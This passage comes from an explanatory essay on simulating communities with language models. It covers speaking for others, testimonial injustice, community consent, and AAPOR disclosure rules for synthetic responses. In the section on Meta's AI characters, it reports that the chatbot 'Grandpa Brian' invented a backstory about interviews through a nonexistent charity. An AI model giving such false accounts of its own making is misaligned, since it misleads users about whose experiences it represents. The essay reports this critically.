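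It matters who decides that people "cannot be reached". The road may be mined, but it may also be that the agency has no interpreter, a visit would cost too much, or a government has refused permission. The organisation making the claim is often the one that would have to pay for asking. A refugee-led group inside a camp may easily reach people whom an agency in the capital can't. An agency that relies on this claim should at least record who made the decision, what they tried and when they will try again. Agnew and colleagues add that some communities may *want* to give up the role of participant, but that the way to find out is to ask them.

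Model predictions are better used in pilot studies, because people still answer the final questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulations to improve an experiment before human participants take it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that models produced false differences between age and gender groups and understated real ones, and it also recommends using models to refine a study's procedures. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that models can complement participants but not replace them.

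Using simulated answers only to pilot a study can still do some harm. One of Kapania's interviewees worried that they could lead researchers to focus on topics that real participants would never have raised. For example, a researcher might spend an hour asking each patient about waiting times when most had stopped coming because of the bus fare. Piloting the questions with even a few patients as well would help catch this.

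### Who is speaking, and who gets believed

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for other people, especially those with less privilege than the speaker, and by what criteria. One of its opening examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native Canadian women in the first person. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed.

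Their objection applied even if her books contained no mistakes. A reader who has a convincing "Native" narrator may feel less need to read a Native author, and a better imitation could make this effect stronger. The same applies to a chatbot that speaks in the first person for a community whose members rarely get published.

In another of Alcoff's opening examples, President Bush declared in 1989 that the voice of the Panamanian people had spoken against their ruler, Manuel Noriega, then planned an invasion. Even if he was right about their opinion of Noriega, the statement had a different effect coming from him than it would have from a Panamanian voter, because it helped to justify a war that the voters had not been asked about. An agency that quotes its own simulation of refugees to support its own plan should expect similar suspicion.

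A listener's prejudice can also determine whose account counts. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases in which a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts her example from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge suspects Ripley of being involved in her fiancé's disappearance because Ripley has the rings her fiancé had promised never to take off. The fiancé's father dismisses this evidence as female intuition. Fricker told the philosopher Stephen Law that in the most severe cases, it is as if the person had said nothing at all.

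A simulation doesn't fit this definition neatly, because an agency that asks no one has no statement to disbelieve. Fricker also recognises a pre-emptive form of the injustice, in which prejudice keeps people from being asked, but an agency that simulates everyone to save money may not be prejudiced against anyone. Prejudice would be a more plausible explanation if the agency interviewed its donors and simulated only its refugees.

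Fricker also draws a more directly relevant distinction, taken from the philosopher Edward Craig, between informants, who tell you something, and sources of information, from whom you can work it out. A guest who tells you it's raining is an informant, but if you infer the rain from the guest's dripping umbrella, the guest is a source of information. Training a model on a community's posts treats its members as sources, even if the model captures their views perfectly. Treating people as sources is normal in research and in census tables. It wrongs them when they have something to say and others won't listen because they already have the model's answer.

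*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) warns that people may come to trust a model's output over marginalised people's own experience. Suppose a refugee reports that a clinic turned her away, and an official replies that, according to a model's simulation, 95% of refugees can see a doctor. Even if the figure is right, it is no reason to doubt her, because she may be one of the other 5%.

Defenders of simulation can fairly answer that human surveys and spokespeople misrepresent groups too. Survey companies choose the questions, and most spokespeople are unelected. In an interview published by Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, the philosopher Wendy Salkin counts Greta Thunberg's climate advocacy for her generation as informal representation. She also includes cases where others treat the only Black person in a room as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin describe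 outsiders who continue to treat someone as a group's spokesperson even though neither that person nor the group accepts the role.

This defence shows that being human doesn't give someone authority, but not that a model has any. According to Townsend and Lupin, a person can sometimes gain authorisation by taking on the role without anyone in the group objecting. But silence means acceptance only if the group knows that someone is speaking for it, and residents of a camp can't object to a persona they have never heard of. A person wrongly treated as a spokesperson can also refuse to answer and suggest someone else. A chatbot may produce a disclaimer, but whether it does depends on its prompt and training, not on any relationship with the group.

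### Liv

Meta ran an AI character called Liv, whose profile described it as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Morrow (2025) reported in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* that the profile carried the label "AI managed by Meta" and that small watermarks identified its family photographs as AI-generated. Meta therefore disclosed that Liv was artificial without showing whose experiences, if anyone's, the character was based on.

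In late December 2024, a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Users then looked for the characters that already existed. Karen Attiah, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked one of these characters, Liv, about its creators, and the chatbot replied that none of them were Black. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), it also wrote, "My existence currently perpetuates harm." Critics called the character "digital blackface".

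On 3 January 2025, Meta removed Liv and 27 other AI characters it had launched in 2023. It called them an early experiment and said it was removing them to fix a bug that had stopped people from blocking them.

Many news reports repeated Liv's description of its creators, but a chatbot's account of how it was made is weak evidence. For example, another of the characters, "Grandpa Brian", presented itself as a Black retiree from Harlem and told Morrow that its makers had interviewed 100 retirees through a New York charity that didn't exist. It then called its life story fictional but based on "real African American elders' lives". Fortune (2025) also quoted that claim, which could be just as false. Meta didn't answer when Morrow asked whether the story was credible.

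Meta could have prevented some of this by publishing how it made the characters. Better data might have made Liv more convincing, but it wouldn't have given Black queer mothers any say in whether the character should exist. They had no formal way to refuse it, and those who came across it couldn't block it. Public anger ended Liv, but a small community with few journalists or followers may not be able to rouse it.

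### Giving a community the power to refuse

Ordinary research ethics requires the consent of each participant, so a simulation with no participants can avoid the requirement. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) gave its simulated people incomes, education levels and races drawn from census data, and says that it needed no informed consent because it involved no human subjects. It also warns that such simulations could reinforce discriminatory assumptions about the health behaviour of marginalised communities, whose consent the researchers had no duty to seek.

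The four CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are unrelated to the Reddit benchmark of the same name. "Authority to control" means that Indigenous peoples, and not only individuals, should govern data about them. Applied to language models, this would let a people refuse a persona built from its elders' recordings even if every elder had signed a consent form. The principles are not themselves law, and they were written for data rather than for simulated people.

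Luo and colleagues propose similar powers for any population that a government simulates. Community members would take part at three stages:

- **Before anyone builds the model**, they would help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about how people behave.
- **During testing**, they would compare its output with their own experience, and developers would treat a mismatch as a fault in the model.
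- **Before the results affect policy**, they would receive them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture, and could formally contest them.

They also want someone other than the organisation that ordered the simulation to control its validation, and a named person or body to answer for each important choice. Asking a community to comment on a finished simulation would not be enough.

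The proposal has two difficulties. The first is that people's reports of their own behaviour are sometimes wrong, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model is wrong. The second is that someone has to act for the community. Nearly 45% of the Rohingya whom UN Bangladesh consulted saw no effective leadership, so one organisation's approval could hide much opposition. UN University's recommendation that refugee-led groups approve Amina faces the same problem. Several groups could each hold a power to refuse, which makes it easier to share than a power to approve, but a single faction could then block a tool that most people want.

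### Consent to reuse and disclosure

People who gave an interview for one purpose may not want a chatbot to use it to speak for them. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research amended in June 2026, covers part of this problem. It requires researchers to tell participants honestly how they will use identifying information. If researchers share that information for another purpose, they must pass on any conditions the participant set.

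That second duty covers only identifiable data. The code also expects researchers to share datasets on request once they have removed identifying details. A refugee's anonymised interview could therefore be used to build a persona without breaching this part of the code, though a law or the data owner's rules might still forbid it. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) notes that AI can raise the risk of people being identified even when their names have been removed from the data.

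A consent form could ask separately whether researchers may quote an interview, let software search it, train a model on it, or use it to create a character that speaks as "I". It should also explain what happens if the person later withdraws. Researchers can easily delete a passage from a retrieval system's document store, but removing its influence from a model's weights is much harder and may require retraining the model.

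AAPOR's new disclosure rules define participants as human beings, which excludes synthetic responses and digital twins. Researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. A headline such as "Poll: 62% of Black voters support the policy" would break the rules if the voters were AI personas. If a study mixes human and synthetic answers, its description must disclose this and give the number of human responses. Researchers must also explain how they generated the synthetic responses, what else they used AI for, and how people checked the results.

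The rules permit synthetic data as long as researchers label it. They also let researchers report that information about validation is "unknown or not available", so a study could meet the disclosure rules without showing that its synthetic answers resemble real people's. A separate rule requires reasonable steps to make results valid, but doesn't specify a test. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a task force report published a month earlier, proposes a fuller disclosure framework.

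AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow its code, but a company that sells synthetic audiences need not be a member. Organisations that publish or combine survey results can therefore matter as much as professional bodies. FiftyPlusOne, which averages American polls, explained its policy in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) after a firm released AI-generated results as a poll. It expects many more such releases.
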